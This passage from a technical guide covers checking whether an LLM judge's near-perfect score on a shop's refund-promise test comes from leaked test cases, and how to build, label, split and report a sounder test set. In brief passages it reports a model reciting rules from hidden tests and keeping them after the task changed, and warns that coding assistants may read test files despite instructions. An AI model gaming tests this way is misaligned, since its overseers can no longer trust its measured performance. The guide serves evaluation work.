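A leak or a lenient grader produces undeserved passes, so the passing cases are the ones to read. For a judge, these are the cases on which it agreed with the expert. The shop's team could read all four forbidden promises that the judge caught and a random sample of 16 of the 45 good conversations. If five of the 45 have some fault, the sample has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them, but if only one does, the chance is 36 percent.

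The reader needs the complete request that the software sent to the model, including retrieved documents and examples. A saved template isn't enough.

The reader should cover the verdict, decide the case from the policy, and then compare. A case that looks obvious once the answer is known may not have been obvious before. Different faults show up in different ways:

- With a leak, the same conversation appears twice in the request, or a field gives away the outcome.
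- With an easy test, the reader gets through 20 conversations without once having to open the refund policy.
- With a lenient grader, the reader can't justify some of the passes.
- With rules written from test failures, the prompt contains oddly specific instructions, such as the one about cracked lampshades.

*AI Evals* recommends that a person annotate at least the first 30 traces without a language model's suggestions, because early suggestions can bias the reader, who may then miss problems that take knowledge of the product to recognize.

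If the team changes the judge because of what it read, it will need new cases for the final measurement.

### 4. Search the final prompt for test cases

Twenty cases are only a sample, but software can search all 50 requests. Each request should contain one test conversation, the one the judge has to grade. The team removes that conversation and searches the remaining text for any of the 50 test conversations.

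An exact search finds conversations that someone copied without changes. A word-sequence search also finds copies with small edits, because it looks for any run of, say, eight consecutive words that occurs in both texts. The developers of *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open training dataset, used a careful version of this search to look for benchmark questions in their data:

1. They standardized the characters, converted everything to lower case and dropped common words such as "the".
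2. They split the benchmark text into overlapping sequences of 13 words.
3. They discarded boilerplate such as exam instructions, along with any sequence that also occurred in the benchmark's own training questions.
4. They searched the dataset for the sequences that remained.

The shop's boilerplate would be its standard greeting, its sign-off and quotations from the refund policy. Without the third step, these would match in almost every request. But in an investigation the team should discard only text it recognizes as boilerplate, because if a training conversation is a copy of a test conversation, discarding every sequence the two sets share would also discard the evidence of leakage.

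#### Why paraphrases escape

A word-sequence search needs an unbroken run of identical words, and a paraphrase breaks up the runs:

| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| Test conversation | "I bought this jacket in the final sale and I want my money back." |
| Example in the prompt | "The jacket was from your final sale, but I would like a refund." |

Both customers describe the same problem, and both conversations would get the same verdict if the assistant promised a refund. The longest sequence of words the two sentences share is "final sale", so an eight-word search misses the match, and a two-word search would flag every conversation about a final sale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open language models, searched the models' training data for questions from 208 benchmarks using eight-word sequences. It states that this search won't find paraphrased or translated questions.

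Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that training on paraphrased test questions, which a word-sequence search can't find, can produce a near-perfect score. They had a language model reword the questions of several benchmarks and then trained small models on the reworded versions. The accuracy of Llama 2 13B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 28.7 to 95.3 percent.

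Yang and colleagues also compared ways of finding the copies. A similarity search converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then compares the lists. Their own method runs a similarity search and then asks a strong language model whether each of the closest matches is really the same question. The table gives F1 scores on US history questions, where guessing at random would score 0.5:

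| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word sequences | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity, standard model | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Similarity, multilingual model | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Similarity, then a language model's check | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The word-sequence search also flagged questions that weren't copies. Two unrelated algebra questions matched because they had the same answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on).

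No single cutoff for the similarity search suited every subject. A cutoff of 0.8 worked well for algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while a cutoff of 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

Newer filters have the same weakness. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tested filters published by several AI developers on pairs of programming problems and training texts that had the same content in different words. No single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the pairs.

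Their results also show that a similarity score alone doesn't prove a match is a duplicate. Even above a similarity of 0.8, only 60 to 85 percent of the matches were real duplicates. Checking only the closest match can also miss duplicates. For problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, the closest match was a duplicate 28 percent of the time, but 76 percent of the problems had a duplicate among the 100 closest matches in each training dataset.

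#### Searching a prompt instead of a training set

A prompt is much smaller than a training set, so the shop can skip the similarity search. Twelve examples and 50 test conversations make 600 pairs, so a language model can compare them all, and someone then reads the pairs it flags. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked their own model against human labels, it wrongly flagged up to 5.5 percent of the pairs that weren't duplicates, which would be about 30 false alarms in 600. It also missed 17 to 30 percent of partial duplicates. A large example store creates too many pairs to compare this way, so a similarity search should narrow them down first.

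A match doesn't prove that the score is too high. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large text collections, found documents that matched the wording of a benchmark question but were unrelated to it. Even a real copy may leave the score unchanged if the judge would have got that case right anyway.

If the search finds nothing, the model may still have memorized the answers. A team can test for this if it can see token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of a text. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) measures these probabilities for a test case twice, once alone and once with another case from the same set in front of it. If the set is new to the model, the extra case usually raises the probabilities, because it shows the model what the set looks like. If the model has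 memorized the set, the extra case tends to disrupt its recall, and the probabilities fall. The contamination score is the share of cases for which they fall.

On models with known training data, this score separated the sets used in training from unseen ones almost perfectly, and about 100 cases were enough for a stable result. Heavily contaminated sets score near 100 percent. But a high score doesn't prove that a particular test set was in the training data, because training on very similar material also produces one.

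### 5. Replace the suspect examples

Suppose the search shows that the shop's team was wrong about its test set, and 10 of the 12 examples in the judge's prompt are also test conversations. Four contain the forbidden promises that the judge caught, and six are good conversations in which the assistant says something that sounds like a promise but isn't.

The team replaces each of the ten examples with a training-set conversation on a similar topic and with the same verdict. The prompt still has 12 examples, but none comes from the test. If the team only deleted the ten, a drop in the score might come from removing the leaked verdicts or from removing useful guidance.

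With the new prompt, the judge agrees with the expert on 41 of the 50 conversations instead of 49:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| Old prompt wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 9 | 50 |

#### McNemar's test

McNemar's test shows whether luck could explain such a difference when two systems have answered the same cases. It excludes the 40 conversations that both prompts got right, because they can't show which prompt is better, and uses only the ten on which the prompts differ. If the prompts were equally good, each of the ten would be equally likely to favor either one.

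Here the split is nine to one. Ten coin tosses can land in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Ten of these have exactly nine heads and one has ten heads, so the chance of at least nine heads is 11 ÷ 1,024. A split this uneven in favor of the new prompt would have been just as surprising, so the exact test doubles the figure:

p = 2 × (10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.02

If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 2 percent of such tests (`binomtest(1, 10).pvalue` in SciPy). The test only shows that the prompts differ, not why, and the 2 percent is not the probability that there was no leak.

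To find out why, the team checks which results changed. Suppose all nine new errors are on the ten conversations it removed from the prompt. On the 40 conversations that were never in the prompt, the judge went from 39 right to 40. A leak would produce this pattern, whereas worse guidance would probably have caused errors among those 40 as well.

The test can easily miss a small leak. Even when all the changes go in one direction, it takes six of them to bring p below 0.05. In the earlier example where someone had pasted in only four of the forbidden promises, the judge could lose at most four cases, which would give a p of 0.125, although the leak accounted for every failure the judge had caught. A team that finds exact copies in its prompt should remove them regardless of the test result.

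#### What else could lower the score

The test score may have fallen only because the new examples are worse. The training set contains clear-cut cases, while the leaked examples were probably hard ones. To check, the team can run both prompts on the development set. If the development score falls about as much as the test score, the new examples are probably the cause. If it hardly changes, the leak is the better explanation.

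The team shouldn't report 82 percent as the corrected score. A judge with a true accuracy of 94 percent, the shop's development score, would get 41 or fewer of 50 right only about once in 370 tests. So something else is probably wrong too. The judge may have overfitted to the development set, or the test conversations may be harder. The judge now catches two of the five forbidden promises and wrongly fails six good conversations, so it has a lower alignment score than a program that passes everything.

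The same approach works for other parts of the input, such as a status field or a suspicious rule. *AI Evals* describes removing one piece of context at a time and comparing the results with human labels to find out what a judge needs. A drop in the score shows that the piece mattered, but removing legitimate information also lowers the score, so the investigator has to check whether the judge would have that piece when it grades a live conversation.

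### 6. Change cases so that the right answer changes

Rewording a test case can show whether the judge depends on particular phrases, but it is a poor way to find a leak. If the jacket conversation is in the prompt, the judge will probably recognize a reworded version and return "fail", which is still correct. The team learns more by changing a fact that the policy depends on. If the customer instead bought the jacket at full price last week, and the policy allows refunds on such purchases, the assistant's promise is fine and the correct verdict becomes "pass". A judge that applies the policy will change its verdict, so a repeated "fail" suggests that it copied or memorized the old one.

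Ten altered conversations can be enough to show a serious problem. A judge that is right 94 percent of the time would get at least eight of them right in 98 percent of such tests, while one that repeated its old correct verdicts would get none right. The expert has to confirm the new correct verdicts, because a small change to the facts can have unexpected consequences under the policy.

MaxxBench applies this idea to coding agents. It takes 89 tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE and changes their requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase file names. Its makers updated the reference solutions and the graders to match. In a replication, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that both of the agents it tested did worse on the altered tasks:

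| Agent | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

These drops suggest that part of each agent's original score depended on the familiar form of the tasks, but they don't prove that the test answers had leaked. A developer can tune a model to a benchmark's style without training it on the test tasks, and the study treats the drops as a sign of such tuning. The altered tasks may also be somewhat harder, which would lower the score even of an agent that had never seen the originals.

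The wrong answers are better evidence. If the agent gives an answer that was correct before the change, it is probably relying on the old task. The study cites an example from a separate report on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that stated rules from hidden tests. When researchers edited a task to contradict one of those rules, the model kept following the old rule.

Some changes to a test question are too small to reveal leakage. Yang and colleagues found a training problem and a test problem in GSM8K that had the same structure but different names and numbers. A model that had learned to solve the training problem by rote could also solve the test problem, even though the answers differ. Changing the jacket's price or the customer's name in the shop's test would be just as uninformative, unless the shop's policy depends on them.

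### 7. Label fresh cases from real use

All the earlier checks reuse the original test in some way. For the last check, the team draws new conversations from recent traffic. The expert labels them before the team runs the judge, so the expert can't see its verdicts.

This check is the only one of the seven that can reveal almost every cause. The score should stay high if the judge is as good as it seemed, but fall if the old answers had leaked, the team had tuned the prompt to the old cases, those cases were easier than real ones, or the expert had followed the judge's suggestions when labeling the old cases.

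A lower score doesn't show which problem caused the near-perfect one, though, so the easier checks are still needed. To test whether the judge's verdicts influenced the original labels, the expert can also relabel some of the old conversations without seeing those verdicts. If her new labels agree with the judge much less often than her old ones did, the verdicts probably influenced the old labels.

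Luck is a bigger problem here than in the replacement test, because the two scores come from different conversations. Fisher's exact test is the counterpart of McNemar's test for separate sets of cases. With an original score of 49 out of 50, the judge would have to score 42 or lower on 50 fresh conversations to bring p below 0.05. A fresh score of 45 would give a p of about 0.20, so the team couldn't tell whether the judge had done worse or the new conversations happened to be harder.

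Traffic also changes. If the shop has just started selling furniture, the judge may do badly on new complaints about delivery damage even though its old score was accurate. If the expert and the judge share a misreading, the score will stay high on fresh cases too. Only a second expert who labels the cases without seeing either set of verdicts could reveal that error.

### Which checks find which causes

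| Cause | Checks most likely to find it | Typical finding | Checks that often miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few failures or only easy cases | Recount, trivial systems | "Pass" every time scores almost as high as the judge. | Prompt search, replacement |
| The grader accepts bad or missing output | Trivial systems, reading | An empty reply passes. | Prompt search, replacement |
| A file name or status field gives the answer | Trivial systems, reading | The judge finds failures without the conversation. | Prompt search |
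| Test cases pasted in as examples | Prompt search, replacement | The cases removed from the prompt become wrong. | Trivial systems |
| The example store reads from the test file | Reversed labels, reading | The verdicts follow the reversed labels. | A search of the saved template |
| Rules written from test failures | Reading, altered cases | A rule fits one conversation and nothing else. | Prompt search, replacement |
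| Repeated tuning on the test set | Fresh cases | The score falls, but nobody finds any copies. | All the others |
| The model learned the cases in training | Altered cases, token probabilities | The model gives old answers to changed questions. | Prompt search, replacement |
| The test is unlike real use | Fresh cases | The score falls most on types of case that the test lacked. | Prompt search, replacement |
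| The labels followed the judge | Blind relabeling, fresh cases | The expert's verdicts change. | All the others |

If every check comes back clean, the judge most likely does agree with the expert on nearly all conversations like those in the test. How likely this is depends on how likely a leak seemed before the checks. Suppose the checks together would find four out of five leaks and never raise a false alarm. Clean results would then lower the chance of a leak to about 3 percent for the team that had a 13 percent chance after seeing its score, but only to 26 percent for the team that had a 64 percent chance. The second team should have someone outside the project repeat the checks, or label a larger batch of fresh cases, before it relies on the score.

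Clean results from the first six checks also don't make up for a small test set. Even if the shop's prompt had contained no leaked examples, the judge's catch rate would be just as uncertain, because the test has only five forbidden promises.

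## Building a test set whose high score can be trusted

The shop's team now knows that its judge's prompt contained ten of the 50 test conversations. The team has repaired the judge, but it can't measure the repair on the old test set because it has read those conversations and changed the prompt in response. It can still use them for development, but it needs new conversations for the final measurement. The team has to make most of the decisions that make the score trustworthy before the judge grades any of the new conversations.

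### Drawing the cases

A random sample of recent logs represents ordinary traffic fairly well but contains few rare failures. If one conversation in ten contains a forbidden promise, the expert has to read about 600 conversations to find 60. If only one in 100 does, she has to read about 6,000. *AI Evals* therefore recommends searching deliberately for rare failures, using signals such as a particular sequence of tool calls, repeated attempts or an unusually long conversation. It also recommends keeping some random cases in every batch, because a search finds only the kinds of failure that someone thought to look for.

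The shop could search for conversations that mention both a final-sale item and a refund, or for refunds that a supervisor later reversed. It shouldn't use the judge for this search. If the expert sees only conversations the judge has already marked as failures, the test will contain only failures the judge can catch, and the judge's catch rate will be close to 100 percent.

The good conversations should come from the random sample. Harmless search results talk a lot about refunds, so the judge would probably raise more false alarms on them than on ordinary traffic. At a failure rate of 10 percent, 67 random conversations contain about 60 passes and 7 failures. If half of the search results are real failures, the expert has to read 106 of them to find the other 53 failures.

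Husain and Shankar accept test cases written by a model when a known failure seldom appears in real data, but they warn that such cases can't show how common the failure is. A team that uses these cases should report the results on them separately.

### Labeling before the judge runs

The expert should record her verdicts before anyone runs the judge, since people who see a model's suggestions tend to adopt them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), for example, used a judge to check whether recommended products were in a catalog, and it discloses that its labeling form displayed the judge's verdict.

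The judge shouldn't see earlier verdicts either. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) added a record of an earlier attempt with a wrong label to judges' prompts. This prevented 48 percent of the corrections the judges would otherwise have made and changed 10 percent of their correct verdicts to the wrong label.

One expert is enough to label the test set at most small and medium-sized companies, according to *AI Evals*. If several people label, they should first work independently, then discuss the cases where they disagree, rewrite the rule that caused the disagreement and relabel the affected cases.

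### Splitting by customer, document or date

The sample code in *Validate Evaluator* splits individual rows at random while keeping the same balance of passes and failures in each set. A shop whose customers write in repeatedly should instead keep all of a customer's messages in the same set. Medical device developers face the same problem with patients. A forum thread, *References for independence of training and testing data sets for device validation*, quotes a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) principle that developers should address every source of dependence, including "patient, data acquisition, and site factors".

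The right unit depends on how an answer could carry over from one set to another:

- **Customer**, if people write in again about the same order.
- **Document**, if someone wrote several questions from each help page.
- **Date**, if complaints come in waves, for example after a faulty delivery. The newest conversations should go into the test set, because the judge will also grade conversations that are newer than the ones used to build it.

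A split by date can still put conversations with the same customer on both sides, so the team should remove that customer from one side. In Python's scikit-learn library, `StratifiedGroupKFold` keeps each group in a single fold and roughly balances the verdicts across folds. With five folds, one can become the training set, two the development set and two the test set.

### Keeping the test file out of reach

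A coding assistant usually runs with its user's permissions, so it can open any file that the developer can open, and it may ignore an instruction not to use the test cases. A separate store is safer:

```
Judge repository (developers and coding assistants can read it)
    judge_prompt.txt
    train.json        may appear in the prompt or example store
    dev.json          for repeated testing

Test store (only the test program can read it)
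    test.json
    runs.log          date, judge version and reason for each run
```

The test program should send the judge only the conversation and the policy, and return only counts for each class, not the failed cases. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox* similarly advises medical device makers to define who may access each dataset and to lock the test data away from development.

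A small team can get much of this protection just by finishing the prompt before it draws and labels the test cases. Nobody can copy the cases into the prompt if they don't exist while the team is writing it.

### How many cases to label

*AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labeled cases for each type of failure, with 10 to 20 percent in the training set and 40 to 45 percent in each of the development and test sets. Where possible, the development and test sets should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures.

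These figures don't fit together at the low end. With 100 labels, a balanced test set has only 20 to 22 failures. To get 30 of each class into it, a team needs 133 to 150 labels in total. *Validate Evaluator* has a lower target, 30 to 50 of each class across the development and test sets combined, which leaves about 15 to 25 failures for the final test. The table shows what different numbers of failures buy, as 95 percent Wilson intervals for the catch rate:

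| Failures in the test set | Judge catches 80% | Judge catches 90% | Judge catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58–92% | 70–97% | 84–100% |
| 30 | 63–90% | 74–97% | 89–100% |
| 50 | 67–89% | 79–96% | 93–100% |
| 100 | 71–87% | 83–94% | 96–100% |

Going from 30 failures to 100 cuts the width of the interval nearly in half. Halving it again would take about 400.

A team needs more failures when the catch rate it requires lies inside the interval. If the shop requires at least 80 percent, a judge that catches 90 of 100 failures meets the requirement, but one that catches 45 of 50 doesn't quite, because its interval starts at 79 percent. The team also needs more cases if many of them come from the same customers. If it wants separate catch rates for open promises and hints, it needs the number of failures in the first column for each kind.

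### Running the test once

Before running the test, the team should write down the catch rate and false-alarm rate it would accept, along with the score it expects.

*Validate Evaluator* allows exactly one run on the test set. If the team uses the result to change the prompt, it needs a new test set for the next final measurement.

People put off replacing test sets because it is expensive. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that device makers naturally want to reuse theirs, and presents experiments in which scores on a small, reused test set rose substantially above true performance. A team that can't afford a new set should at least report how often it has used the old one.

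### The repaired judge on 120 fresh conversations

The shop exceeds the guidance and collects 60 failures and 60 passes for its test. The repaired judge grades them once:

| | Judge says fail | Judge says pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert says fail | 46 | 14 | 60 |
| Expert says pass | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 51 | 69 | 120 |

The catch rate is 77 percent, with an interval of 65 to 86 percent, whereas the old test's interval was 38 to 96 percent. The false-alarm rate is 8 percent, with an interval of 4 to 18 percent.

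The judge agrees with the expert on 101 of the 120 conversations, or 84 percent. But half of the test cases are failures, compared with a tenth of the shop's traffic. To estimate the agreement on real traffic, the team weights the two classes by how common they are:

agreement = failure rate × catch rate + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

At a failure rate of 10 percent, this gives 0.10 × 0.767 + 0.90 × 0.917, or 90 percent. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range of about 81 to 95 percent. The same calculation works for other failure rates:

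| Conversations with a forbidden promise | Agreement of the repaired judge | Agreement of a program that passes everything | Share of the judge's "fail" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 51% |
| 1% | 92% | 99% | 9% |

At the shop's failure rate, the judge has the same alignment score as a program that never reads a conversation, yet it catches three failures in four. In 1,000 conversations, it would mark about 152 as failures, of which 77 would contain a forbidden promise. If the expert read 152 conversations chosen at random instead of those the judge marked, she would find about 15 that contain one.

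The judge is useful for choosing which conversations the expert should review, but it isn't good enough to replace her because it would miss about 23 of every 100 forbidden promises. Its catch rate is below the 80 percent minimum in *Validate Evaluator*, and the interval rules out the target of more than 90 percent.

### Correcting a production pass rate

The shop then runs the judge on 1,000 new, unlabeled conversations, and the judge passes 849 of them. The team can estimate the assistant's pass rate from that 84.9 percent with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate.

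The judge passes a good conversation with a probability of 1 minus the false-alarm rate, and a bad one with a probability of 1 minus the catch rate. If c is the catch rate, f the false-alarm rate and t the true pass rate, then:

measured pass rate = t × (1 − f) + (1 − t) × (1 − c)

Multiplying this out and collecting the terms that contain t gives:

measured pass rate = (1 − c) + t × (c − f)

Solving for t gives the formula:

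t = (measured pass rate + c − 1) ÷ (c − f)

For the shop, this is (0.849 + 0.767 − 1) ÷ (0.767 − 0.083), or about 90 percent. The formula comes from medicine, where *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease.

The estimate is less certain than one might expect from 1,000 conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval formula that accounts for chance variation in both the labeled and the unlabeled cases. For the shop, the interval is 82 to 100 percent. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, which the shop measured on only 60 good conversations, so running the judge on a million more conversations would raise the lower limit by less than one percentage point.

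To get the narrowest interval with rates like the shop's, Lee and colleagues' rule would instead split the 120 labels into about 27 failures and 93 passes. That would shrink the margin from about 11 points to 9. But the catch rate would then depend on just 27 failures, so a team has to choose between a narrower interval and a more precise catch rate.

#### When counting by hand is better

The expert could estimate the pass rate without the judge. If she labeled 120 random conversations and passed 108, the Wilson interval would run from 83 to 94 percent, which is narrower than the corrected interval. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge does better than the same number of hand labels. At a true pass rate of 90 percent, the judge must be right on about 93 percent of both passes and failures. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models'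 answers, met the condition for that task. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The shop can reuse the same 120 labels to correct the judge's results for next month's conversations, even if the failure rate has changed, as long as the judge's two error rates haven't. Counting failures by hand would take new labels every month.

This is also why the correction works with a balanced test set, while some alternatives don't. One alternative, prediction-powered inference, takes the measured pass rate and adds the average difference between the expert's verdicts and the judge's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples this method gives more precise estimates than the Rogan-Gladen correction, but the proof assumes that the labeled cases are a random sample of the same traffic. In the shop's balanced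 test, the expert passed 60 conversations and the judge passed 69, so the method would subtract 7.5 points and put the assistant at 77 percent instead of 90.

### When the correction breaks down

If the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate, the formula divides by zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in an ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated quality gate failed none of 100 conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. Both rates were therefore zero, and no formula could recover the failure rate from the gate's results.

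The language model behind that evaluation had flagged many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and failures on a few fixed checks. A team should therefore measure the error rates of the final verdict it reports, after all the software that processes the model's output.

The formula can also return impossible values. If the shop's judge passed 95 percent of new conversations, the corrected pass rate would be 105 percent. The corrected rate exceeds 100 percent whenever the measured rate is above 92 percent, the share of good conversations that the judge passed in the test. It falls below zero whenever the measured rate is below 23 percent, the share of failures that the judge passed. Such results are usually cut off at 0 or 100 percent, but a cut-off result of 100 doesn't show that the assistant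 is perfect, because chance may have moved the measured rate or the judge's error rates may be wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate depended on three labeled cases, and three of the four corrected figures came out below zero.

A judge's error rates measured on one system may not hold for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. A judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates widened that to 33 points. The judge's Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. If the shop switches its assistant to a new model, it should label some of the new assistant's conversations before comparing the two versions.

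Related cases make the interval too narrow here as well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a classifier's results on pairs of comments about research papers and calculated its interval by repeatedly resampling whole papers. The shop could resample whole customers in the same way, keeping each customer's cases together.

### Reporting the score

A reader who sees only "90 percent agreement" can't tell the repaired judge from a program that passes everything. The shop's report could look like this:

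```
Refund judge, version 7
Caught 46 of 60 forbidden promises: 77% (95% interval 65–86%)
Wrongly failed 5 of 60 good conversations: 8% (4–18%)
Agreement at a 10% failure rate: 90% (81–95%); passing everything: 90%
Cases: November 2026 logs, no customers shared with development.
  Passes drawn at random; 7 failures at random, 53 by search.
  Labeled by one expert before the judge ran. None removed.
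Earlier uses of this test set: 0

Assistant's pass rate: 90% (82–100%), corrected from 849 of 1,000
```

The FDA asks for similar details in its January 2025 draft guidance for AI-enabled medical devices. It says makers should describe where the test data came from, how many cases it included, who set the reference labels and any known limitations. They should also give a confidence interval with every performance estimate. Fiedler adds that a report should state whether a score is corrected and which sources of chance variation its interval covers. The shop's intervals account for which conversations were chosen, but not for the expert's mistakes or for differences between the failures a search can find and those it can't.

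### What a small team can skip

The shop's expert reads about 173 conversations to fill the test set. At two minutes each, that takes nearly six hours, and every replacement set takes just as long. A product with ten types of failure would need ten such sets, so a small team can't do this for all of them.

*AI Evals* recommends building a judge only for failures that persist after the team has fixed the product's prompt, because a judge requires at least 100 labels and weekly maintenance. If code can check a condition directly, such as whether the order system shows a refund, the team needs no human labels for it. Many teams can start without a judge by having one expert spend half an hour reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change.

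A team that only wants to know its product's pass rate can label a random sample by hand and skip the balanced test set and the correction. It also doesn't need a second expert, special labeling software or a locked test store if it labels the test cases after finishing the prompt. Blind labeling takes no extra time, so the team gains little by skipping it.

If the team can label only 100 conversations, its test set will have about 20 failures. A judge that catches 16 of them has a catch rate between 58 and 92 percent. The team can use such a judge to find conversations worth reading, but the team should keep labeling random ones by hand and add the failures it finds to the next test set.
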